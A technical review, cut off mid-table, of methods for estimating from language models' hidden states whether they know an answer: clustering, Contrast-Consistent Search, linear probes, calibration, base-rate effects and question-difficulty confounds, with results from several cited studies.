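Hidden states can contain a good deal of information about whether a model knows an answer without forming two distinct clusters. Two equally common Gaussian groups with the same spread form separate peaks only if their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. The probes that Aijaz and colleagues trained to separate known from unknown questions reached 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. If the probe scores fit this Gaussian pattern, Gemma-4-31B's would form a single peak, and even Llama's would form two peaks with a dip of only about 8% between them.

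These figures are also for the best direction that training with labels could find, and they exclude the weak questions, which would probably fill the dip. The signal seems real, because the subject's popularity alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of at most 0.60, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5. But k-means has no labels to guide it to this direction, and other differences between questions are much larger.

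### What the clusters usually represent

A model needs to represent the task, the topic and the expected form of the answer to predict the next token, so these tend to dominate its hidden states. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2024) ran k-means on hidden states at the end of instructions. For LLaMA-7B, the clusters matched the tasks with an adjusted Rand index of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yin and colleagues cluster the texts of answers instead, because hidden states mix meaning with syntax.

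Wording can matter more than topic. In *Density Field State Space Models*, Shinde (2026) examined 445 factual prompts in 19 categories, such as currencies and physics. The model was a heavily compressed version of Mamba-2 1.3B, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of using attention as a transformer does. For each category, Shinde took the average cosine similarity between prompts within the category and subtracted their average similarity to prompts in other categories.

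| Layer (of 48) | Average separation | Best-separated category | Worst-separated category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | Continents, 0.554 | Physics, −0.066 |
| 14 | 0.196 | Continents, 0.498 | Medicine, 0.003 |
| 32 | 0.178 | Continents, 0.336 | Physics, 0.026 |
| 46 | 0.062 | Currencies, 0.102 | Medicine, 0.011 |

The prompts about continents all used one template, as did those about currencies, while those about physics and medicine varied in wording. Shinde concludes that the early layers sort prompts by syntax, not meaning. Wording is probably not the whole explanation, because Shinde gives "The capital of [X] is" as an example of a uniform template, yet capitals had a separation of only 0.2 to 0.3. Writing the same questions in several templates would separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

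The model rarely ranked the correct answer first, even for capital cities. Its hidden states still formed orderly categories, so clear clusters are not evidence that a model knows the answers. The result may not hold for transformers or larger models.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) clustered transformers' hidden states at the last prompt token for 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Their method estimates the density of vectors around each question from the distance to its sixteenth-nearest neighbour. Each density peak becomes a cluster, unless the dip between it and a neighbouring peak is small enough to be due to chance. Unlike k-means, the method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters can have any shape.

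Without examples in the prompt, the clusters in Llama-3-8B matched the subjects only loosely, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) below 0.27. With five worked examples before each question, the ARI reached 0.82 in the early layers, where more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from one subject. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so questions on the same subject probably had the same examples in a different order, and some of this clustering may reflect that shared text.

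Fine-tuning the model on such questions mainly affected the later layers, where over 70% of the questions fell into a few large clusters. In each of these, more than 90% of the questions shared one answer letter. Such a cluster indicates whether the answer is A or B, not whether the model knows it. Doimo and colleagues also suggest that when a model is unsure, its hidden states lie near the boundaries between answers. If so, questions whose answers the model doesn't know would be scattered around the edges of several clusters instead of forming their own.

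Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) made the closest published attempt to cluster first and label afterwards, in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. They gave models false claims with invented citations, recorded hidden states from the responses, and compressed these states to 100 dimensions. They then ran k-means and chose the k that brought each cluster's share of hallucinated responses closest to 0% or 100%. The clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had slightly more hallucinations than the rest.

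This was a poor test of the idea, however, because the researchers pooled vectors from different layers, using five selected layers for each hallucinated response and all 32 for each of the others. The plotted vectors formed a horn shape that followed the layers, so differences between layers may have hidden any difference between responses.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a related method that tries to find what a model knows without using labels. CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair of statements, one of which must be true, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

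The hidden states of the two versions differ partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No". It then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes the trivial solution of giving everything 0.5. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

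Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding wrong answers to the prompt to mislead the model lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both namings on the test set and reported the better one, so even this method used labels for the final step. They also outline a way to name the sides without labels.

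### The most prominent feature

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well. For example, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question about music, and the reverse for all others, which would make both terms of the loss zero. The proof shows only that such a probe can exist, so the researchers also tested whether training would find one.

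Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS, principal component analysis and k-means with two clusters all did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the methods predicted her opinion. CCS and principal component analysis also agreed with each other more than their accuracies would imply, although principal component analysis does not use consistency. They concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

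Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this result occurs because models represent combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", as well as individual words. The effect of the added word alone should cancel out, because both versions of a question end with it. Suppose that the two versions differ by 5 on some coordinate when the added word is "Banana" and by 3 when it is "Shed". Subtracting the average difference of 4 leaves +1 and −1, which separate the prompts by added word.

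Their remedy, cluster normalisation, subtracts a separate average for each cluster, so both differences become 0. It clusters the contrast pairs by their midpoints, where the difference between true and false should cancel, and then normalises the "Yes" and "No" vectors within each cluster. The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B with and without cluster normalisation.

| Test | Method | Without | With | Probe trained with labels |
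|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| No added distraction | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| | Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation helped most when the distraction was crude, but it did not make the methods less sensitive to the prompt. In the last test, telling the model to read each claim literally raised the accuracy of the top principal component from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without normalisation.

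### Later findings

Different random starting points can lead CCS to different probes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) avoids this by rewriting the search as a problem with an exact solution, and its method performs about as well as CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This method reached 77% on GSM8K and 91% on TruthfulQA, compared with 67% and 63% for CCS, even though CCS was given the best layer and the better naming of its clusters.

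Prominent features remain a problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, using prompts in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and cluster normalisation "did not appreciably improve" the results for CCS. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

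Labels can make a large difference in detecting wrong answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluBench, a set of freely generated answers, two probes trained with labels reached AUROCs of about 0.91, while every method without labels was close to chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including the two probes.

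All of these methods separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones, rather than known questions from unknown ones. CCS would be hard to adapt to known and unknown questions because a factual question has no opposite to pair it with, and the second term of the loss pushes every answer towards certainty, including answers the model doesn't know. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer, and found that the methods assigned about the same confidence to both. CCS partly separated the examples by dataset.

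### Testing the clusters before using them

The first check is to compare the clusters with the topic, template, answer format and language of the questions, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). If the ARI is high for any of these, the cluster names will mostly reflect which topics or templates the model handles well. The ARI is less suitable for comparing the clusters with the known and unknown labels, because ten clusters can't match two groups even if each cluster contains only known or only unknown questions. A better measure is how accurately the cluster names predict the labels of held-out questions.

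If the clusters follow topic, one can subtract each topic's average hidden state from the hidden states of its questions and cluster again. In the example with four questions, this moves both known questions to (1, 0) and both unknown ones to (−1, 0), so k-means will separate the known from the unknown. If the clusters follow template, one can subtract each template's average instead.

Subtracting each topic's average can also remove part of the signal. Suppose the model knows 90% of the geography questions and 10% of the music questions, and the knowledge coordinate is 1 for known questions and −1 for unknown ones. The topic averages are then 0.8 and −0.8. Subtracting them moves known geography questions from 1 to 0.2 and unknown music questions from −1 to −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4. Laurito and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering the midpoints of contrast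 pairs, but single questions have no midpoint. Normalising by topics assigned in advance is therefore safer than normalising by clusters found in the hidden states, because those clusters might separate known questions from unknown ones.

The final step is to compare the named clusters with the plain centroid rule, using the same labels and the same held-out questions for both. A second useful baseline ignores the hidden states and gives every question the majority label for its topic. If the named clusters don't beat both baselines, there is no reason to use them. With fifty labels and ten clusters, each name depends on only five questions on average, so the comparison needs repeating with several random sets of fifty.

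## Checking the estimate against measured accuracy

The centroid rule classifies every question as known or unknown to the model, even if the two groups differ only in topic. Checking whether these classifications are accurate requires asking the model new questions with established answers, repeating each one, and comparing how often the model is right with the estimate. The calculation is simple, but the test can easily make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

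### Keeping the test questions separate

The test questions must not be used to build the estimate. Besides the reference set, this requires a selection set for choosing the layer, token position and cut-off, and a test set for evaluating the finished rule once. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this for trained probes by holding out 20% of the training questions, using them to choose the settings and to convert scores into probabilities, and then running each chosen probe once on the test questions.

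If there are too few labelled questions for three sets, nested cross-validation can reuse them. Di Cicco set aside a random fifth of his 444 programming tasks and divided the rest into five parts. For every combination of layer and penalty on large weights, he trained a probe on four parts and scored it on the remaining one, rotating the parts. He then retrained a probe with the best combination on all five parts and scored it on the tasks set aside. He did this for 50 random splits and averaged the results. A task can be used for testing in some splits and for choosing the settings in others, but never for both in the same split.

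### Precision and the base rate

AUROC measures how well the scores rank questions. Acting on a verdict also requires a cut-off, and then three other quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of known questions that the rule calls known, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unknown questions that it calls known. Precision is the share of questions called known that the model really knows. If b is the base rate, S the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate, then

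precision = bS / (bS + (1 − b)F)

Suppose S is 85% and F is 15%. If the model knows half of a collection of 1,000 questions, the rule labels 425 of the known questions and 75 of the unknown ones as "known", so its precision is 85%. If the model knows only 100 of the 1,000, the rule labels 85 of the known questions and 135 of the unknown ones as "known". Its precision falls to about 39%, so most of its "known" labels are wrong.

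The AUROC is the same in both collections, about 0.93 if the scores follow the equal-Gaussian model. Raising the cut-off until F is 2% would increase precision in the second collection to 74%, but the rule would then label only half of the known questions as known.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A small neural network used hidden states to detect the tokens at which hallucinations begin, which made up 2.4% of all tokens. Its AUROC was 0.900, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.330. The chance level for this measure is the base rate, whereas for AUROC it is always 0.5 (*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, 2026). The detector therefore did far better than chance, but on average about two in three of its alarms would be false.

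Plain accuracy also depends on the base rate. Liu, Jain and colleagues (*LLM Microscope*, 2025) used the hidden state at the answer's first token to predict whether the answer was correct, with about 75% accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, accuracy was 75.9%, but predicting "correct" every time would have given 69.9%, and the AUROC was only 0.647. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was similar at 78.2%, but always predicting the more common outcome would have given 56.7%, and the AUROC was 0.774.

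### Calibration by score band

If the estimate is a probability, it should match the measured success rate. One can check this by sorting the test questions into bands by predicted probability and comparing the two within each band. Here is a made-up example with 200 questions:

| Average prediction | Questions | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 5% |
| 35% | 40 | 20% |
| 65% | 40 | 45% |
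| 90% | 60 | 70% |

Measured accuracy rises with predicted accuracy across the bands, but every prediction is too high. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and measured accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each band. In this example it is (60 · 5 + 40 · 15 + 40 · 20 + 60 · 20)/200, or 14.5 percentage points. If each question is sampled repeatedly, the measured rate can be the share of all answers in the band that were correct, which allows weak questions to be included.

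Platt scaling is a common correction. It converts the score s into a probability using two numbers, a and c, fitted to labelled questions outside the test set:

P(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · s + c)))

Under the equal-Gaussian model, a is 1/(2σ²) and c is the log-odds of the base rate. If only the base rate changes, only c needs to change. For example, if the base rate falls from a half to a tenth because the language model knows fewer of the questions in a new collection, c falls by ln 9, or about 2.2.

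A probe can rank statements well and still be poorly calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested probes on medical statements written in different registers, or levels of formality. The probes' average calibration error was 0.341, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135, still well above the usual standard of 0.05. For one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. A cut-off chosen on textbook questions could therefore fail on the same questions in a patient's words.

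### How many test questions

A measured accuracy of p on n questions has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 80% accuracy on 50 questions, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Precision is less certain because it depends only on the questions labeled as known. If 20 questions are labeled as known and the model knows 16 of them, precision is also 80%, but the margin is about 18 points.

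Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, where the interval describes the variation among his 50 random splits. All of the splits use the same 444 tasks, so repeating them doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of tasks. A standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUROC, applied to the 178 tasks the model solved and the 266 it failed, gives a margin of roughly 0.03.

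Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply three checks to any detector with an AUROC above 0.85. They resample the test set 1,000 times with replacement to see how much the AUROC varies. They shuffle the test labels to see whether the AUROC falls to 0.5. They also compare the detector with a baseline that uses only the text, and treat a gap below 0.05 as a sign that the hidden states may add nothing. Almost any detector would pass the shuffling check, because random labels give an average AUROC of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores. Shuffling the labels before training and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, is more informative because it shows how much of the score comes from searching through many settings.

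### Early evidence: knowledge about an entity

KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), which Gottesman and Geva published in 2024, scores how much a model knows about a person or thing overall. It gives the model a prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon", averages the hidden states at the end of the name over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model, and applies a trained linear probe to the result.

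The researchers tested KEEN on entities from PopQA, with about five questions for each. For entities KEEN had not been trained on, the correlation between its score and the share of questions the model answered correctly was 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. The correlation for an entity's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, was at most 0.32. KEEN's scores were generally too high for entities the models knew little about and too low for those they knew well. This is expected of an imperfect predictor trained to minimise squared error, because staying close to the average reduces its error.

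Gottesman and Geva also tested whether the scores change when a model's knowledge does. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 entities selected because they showed this mismatch, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The model appeared to still hold the information, since passing the intermediate hidden states straight to the second-to-last layer restored the accuracy. An estimate that worked before fine-tuning therefore needs to be tested again afterwards.

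### "No Answer Needed": testing the centroid direction

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the centroid rule. They score a question by its position along the line between the two averages, measured from the midpoint. This score equals the nearest-centroid score s(h) divided by 2‖k − u‖, so the two scores have the same sign and rank questions in the same order.

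The study covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model and other TriviaQA questions to calculate the direction. They tested the direction on held-out trivia questions and on five other sets of questions, which covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, simple sums, the winners of Olympic gold medals, and GSM8K word problems. The table shows the AUROC.

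| Model | Trivia | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
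| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction transferred well to cities and sums, less well to medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K. For five of the six models, it worked better on cities than on the trivia it came from, so the city questions may be easier to predict.

One baseline used no hidden states from the model. It trained a logistic regression on text embeddings of the questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On held-out trivia, this baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85. A good result on trivia alone is therefore weak evidence that the direction captures anything beyond the text of the question. The comparison does favour the baseline, however, because its weights were learned and the direction is only a difference of averages.

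The other collections provide better evidence. The direction beat the text baseline on birth years and cities for every model, usually by a wide margin. It also beat a second baseline, the model's stated confidence. The other factual and arithmetic results included two exceptions. The text baseline did better on medals for Qwen, and Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.913 on sums.

A ranking transfers to a new kind of question more easily than a cut-off does. On the cities questions, Ministral's AUROC was 0.840, but a cut-off chosen on trivia gave an accuracy of only 50%. Qwen's figures were 0.842 and 51.5%. These accuracies appear to give correct and incorrect answers equal weight, so a rule that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Directions and cut-offs calculated from the cities questions themselves gave 77% and 76%, about the best that an AUROC of 0.84 allows under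 the equal-Gaussian model. When applying a reference set to a new kind of question, it is therefore worth labelling at least enough new questions to reset the cut-off.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the method gave robust results with 160 labelled trivia questions and did as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540. That is encouraging for small reference sets, although 160 is still about three times as many as fifty.

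The extreme scores mostly make sense. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The wrong answers with the highest scores were often near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. Models that sometimes wrote "I don't know" did so mainly on questions with very low scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also captures confidence, which would explain the refusals and the high scores for near misses.

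### A test on 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues measured knowledge more thoroughly, collecting eight answers per question from each of five models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. A different language model wrote the questions from Arabic Wikipedia. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Every model failed on more than half of the facts even in the most popular tenth.

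To test how stable the labels were, the researchers drew eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for 5,004 of the facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known ones, but for only 59.6% of weak ones. Only one of 1,814 unknown facts became known. This supports leaving weak facts out when training a probe, since many of their labels depend on which answers happened to be sampled.

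The linear probes, trained on 5,000 questions per model, reached an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Popularity or question length alone never exceeded 0.60. These two controls are useful, but they don't include subject area or a classifier that uses only the question's text. Such a classifier was a strong baseline on trivia.

Aijaz and colleagues report that the probe did worse on larger models, and suggest that a larger model's knowledge is harder to detect with a linear classifier. But the trend rests on three models from two families, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest signal on trivia in their largest model, so neither trend looks reliable yet.

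The test used equal numbers of known and unknown questions and no weak ones. Real collections differ in both respects. Under the equal-Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.890 means that a cut-off halfway between the groups labels 81% of known facts and 19% of unknown facts as known. Gemma-4-31B knows about 13% of the Arabic facts, and about 83% are unknown to it. Even without counting weak facts, only about 39% of the facts that the probe labelled as known would then be known.

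Weak facts make up only about 4% of that collection. If they lie halfway between known and unknown facts, including them would lower the AUROC for separating known facts from all others from 0.89 to 0.88. Weak facts are much more common in some other collections. The two middle categories made up 37% of the questions that Li and colleagues put to Qwen2-7B. If weak facts were as common as unknown ones, the same calculation would give an AUROC of 0.81.

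### Would one sampled answer do better?

The simplest alternative to a probe is to sample one answer and grade it. Aijaz and colleagues found that when this answer was wrong, the label based on the full set of eight answers was "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time. The table shows how often labels based on fewer answers matched it.

| Model | Unknown facts, one answer | Known or weak facts, one answer | Known or weak facts, four answers |
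|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.7% | 67% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98.9% | 61% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 99.0% | 63% | 89% |

A single answer can only give the label "known" or "unknown", so it always mislabels weak facts. The comparison also slightly favours the single answer, because it is one of the eight answers that determined the correct label.

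A precision of 91% to 97% can't be compared directly with the probes' AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, because precision depends on how many of the facts are unknown. Labeling every fact "unknown" would be right 71% to 88% of the time. For Gemma-4-31B, the probe's "unknown" labels would be right about 96% of the time, by the same Gaussian estimate as before and again ignoring weak facts.

The single answer is still much better, because it catches nearly all the unknown facts. With a cut-off halfway between the groups, the probe would catch 81% of them. To catch 99.7%, it would also have to flag about 84% of the known facts. A single answer flags at most a quarter of the known facts, since a known fact is defined as one the model gets right at least 75% of the time.

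Grading sampled answers requires already having the correct one. Sampling is therefore the better way to label a large set of facts with established answers, but a hidden-state estimate can also be applied to questions whose answers nobody has looked up.

The probe and repeated sampling can also be combined to label a collection faster. Drawing eight answers per question from Gemma-4-12B took about 39 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Starting with one answer and drawing more only when it was correct would take about 7 hours. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that using the probe for the first step would reduce this to 3 hours, but this assumes the probe works as well on the whole collection as on the balanced extremes, which they have not tested.

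### Mathematics and code

Hidden states contain information about success in mathematics before the model starts to answer, but the trivia direction, which failed on GSM8K, seems to miss it. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues calculated the direction from GSM8K itself, its accuracy was 65% to 67%. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics problems and got average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79 for two Qwen models specialised in mathematics.

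The signal may get weaker as models reason more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Part of the drop in AUROC could be noise, because one of the three equally weighted tests in the average is AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The model failed only two of them at the highest setting, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked those two. But in a separate test on 2,975 competition problems, the correlation between predicted and measured success rates also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40.

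For code, Di Cicco trained a logistic regression to predict from the hidden state, before Qwen3-4B wrote anything, whether its first program would pass its tests. The first program passed on 40% of the tasks. The AUROC was 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length, so success is fairly predictable at that point. However, the probe may be detecting how long the solution will be. Di Cicco limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so a task that needs a longer answer fails even if the model could solve it, and a probe that predicted solution length would do well. Controlling for prompt length would only partly reveal this.

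The words in the prompt alone may also predict much of the outcome. On LiveCodeBench, the source of Di Cicco's tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones. For two Qwen coding models, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, while the word counts scored 0.86 and 0.84. For a small DeepSeek model, the word counts did slightly better, scoring 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. Di Cicco's study has no such baseline. Comparing one model's probe with a probe that uses another model's hidden states would further test whether the signal is specific to the first model.

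### From trained probes to centroids

Of these studies, only Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a difference of averages. Aijaz and colleagues, Di Cicco, Lugoloobi and colleagues, and Gottesman and Geva trained linear probes, and Liu and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees.

A trained probe can succeed where the centroid rule does badly because the direction that best classifies the examples need not be the line between the averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose the centroids differ by 2 on each of two independent coordinates, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 on the first coordinate and 5 on the second. Along the line between the centroids, the groups are 4/√26, or 0.78, standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. A probe that relies mostly on the first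 coordinate can separate them by 2.04 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.93.

A high AUROC for a trained probe therefore shows that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can use, but not that the centroid rule will find it, especially with only a few dozen examples. It is safer to infer that if the centroid rule works, a linear probe with enough training examples should do about as well or better on similar questions, although it may transfer less well to different ones.

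Comparing the reported scores doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the tests also differed. Two of the studies used versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The centroid direction had an AUROC of 0.804 on trivia, and the trained probe had 0.953 on facts from Arabic Wikipedia. But the probe only had to separate the extremes, and its labels came from eight answers instead of one. Calculating two centroids from the probe's 5,000 hidden states would take seconds and would show how close the centroid direction comes to 0.953 on the same data.

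## Telling the model's own knowledge from the ease of the question

An estimate can agree well with a model's measured accuracy without containing any information specific to that model. Hidden states reflect a question's topic, difficulty and how famous its subject is, all of which affect how well almost any model does. An estimate based only on these features measures how easy the question is. It would be much the same for every model, so it would miss the questions on which a particular model does unusually well or badly.

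In this made-up example, two models answer 100 questions, and a predictor scores each question only by the fame of its subject:

| Subject | Questions | Model A | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | Right | Right | 0.9 |
| Obscure | 40 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |
| In between | 10 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| In between | 10 | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |

Model A is right on 50 questions and wrong on 50, which gives 2,500 pairs of one right and one wrong. The question it got right has the higher score in 2,400 pairs and the same score in the other 100. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.98 for both models. But on the 20 questions where the models differ, every score is 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.5.

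Even a much cruder predictor, one that can only label questions easy or hard, would score fairly well. Its AUROC would be 0.70 if it misjudged a quarter of the famous subjects and a quarter of the obscure ones, and split each group of disputed questions evenly.

### Shortcuts in the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. One is to recognise the subject area. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B's success rate tended towards 0 or 1 depending on the area, so the area was often enough to predict success. Another is to recognise the type of question, since a model can guess the answer to a two-option question half the time. Faulty labels can also help a predictor. If the only accepted answer for Daniel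 Bernoulli's field is "physics", other correct answers count as wrong, and the predictor can learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer lists.

Seo and colleagues measure the model-specific part by subtracting the AUROC of a predictor that uses only information about the question from the AUROC of one that uses the hidden state. If the question-only predictor scored 0.70 and the hidden-state predictor scored 0.80, the model-specific part would be 0.10. This method tends to underestimate the model-specific part because the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a model is more likely to have learned a fact that appears often in its training data, but the subtraction counts this effect entirely as information about the question.

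Difficulty is particularly easy to find in hidden states. On the competition mathematics problems that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, probes predicted difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a rank correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with correlations of up to 0.88 for difficulty ratings based on people's results and 0.58 for ratings based on language models' results.

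These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat. The student ratings draw on many people's results, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each success rate from 50 attempts or, for the largest model, only five. Noise in the success rates lowers the correlation that any probe can reach. But a probe meant to detect a model's knowledge could clearly score well by detecting general difficulty instead.

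### Comparing with another model's hidden states

If the signal comes only from the question, another model's hidden states should predict whether the model answers correctly just as well as its own do. Ashuach and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three target models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target, they trained a self-probe on its own hidden states and external probes on those of the other two models and of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text embedding model. All the probes for a given target predicted whether that target answered correctly.

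The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). HotpotQA normally comes with documents, but the researchers left these out so that the models had to rely on memory. They trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state at the end of the question in every fifth layer, then averaged the AUROC over those layers.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no clear advantage. On factual questions, they did slightly better than probes on the embedding model, but for two of the three target models they did no better than probes on another language model. Gemma's self-probe did better, but Gemma's hidden states were also unusually good at predicting the other models' results, so they may just represent questions better. In mathematics, both kinds of external probe matched the self-probes.

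This doesn't rule out information specific to the target model. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects what one model knows will also predict the other's results fairly well. In the 100-question example, a perfect detector of model B's knowledge would predict model A's success with an AUROC of 0.80, without using any information from model A.

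Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other does not. On these questions, the detector of model B's knowledge would always be wrong about model A, giving an AUROC of 0. They did not retrain the probes on this subset, because model A is right on these questions exactly when model B is wrong. A probe trained on them could reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting model B's knowledge and predicting the opposite for model A.

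The table shows the self-probe's lead in AUROC over the best probe on another language model. The results come from an extended version of the experiment that adds a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both a target and a source of hidden states.

| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreement | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
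| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
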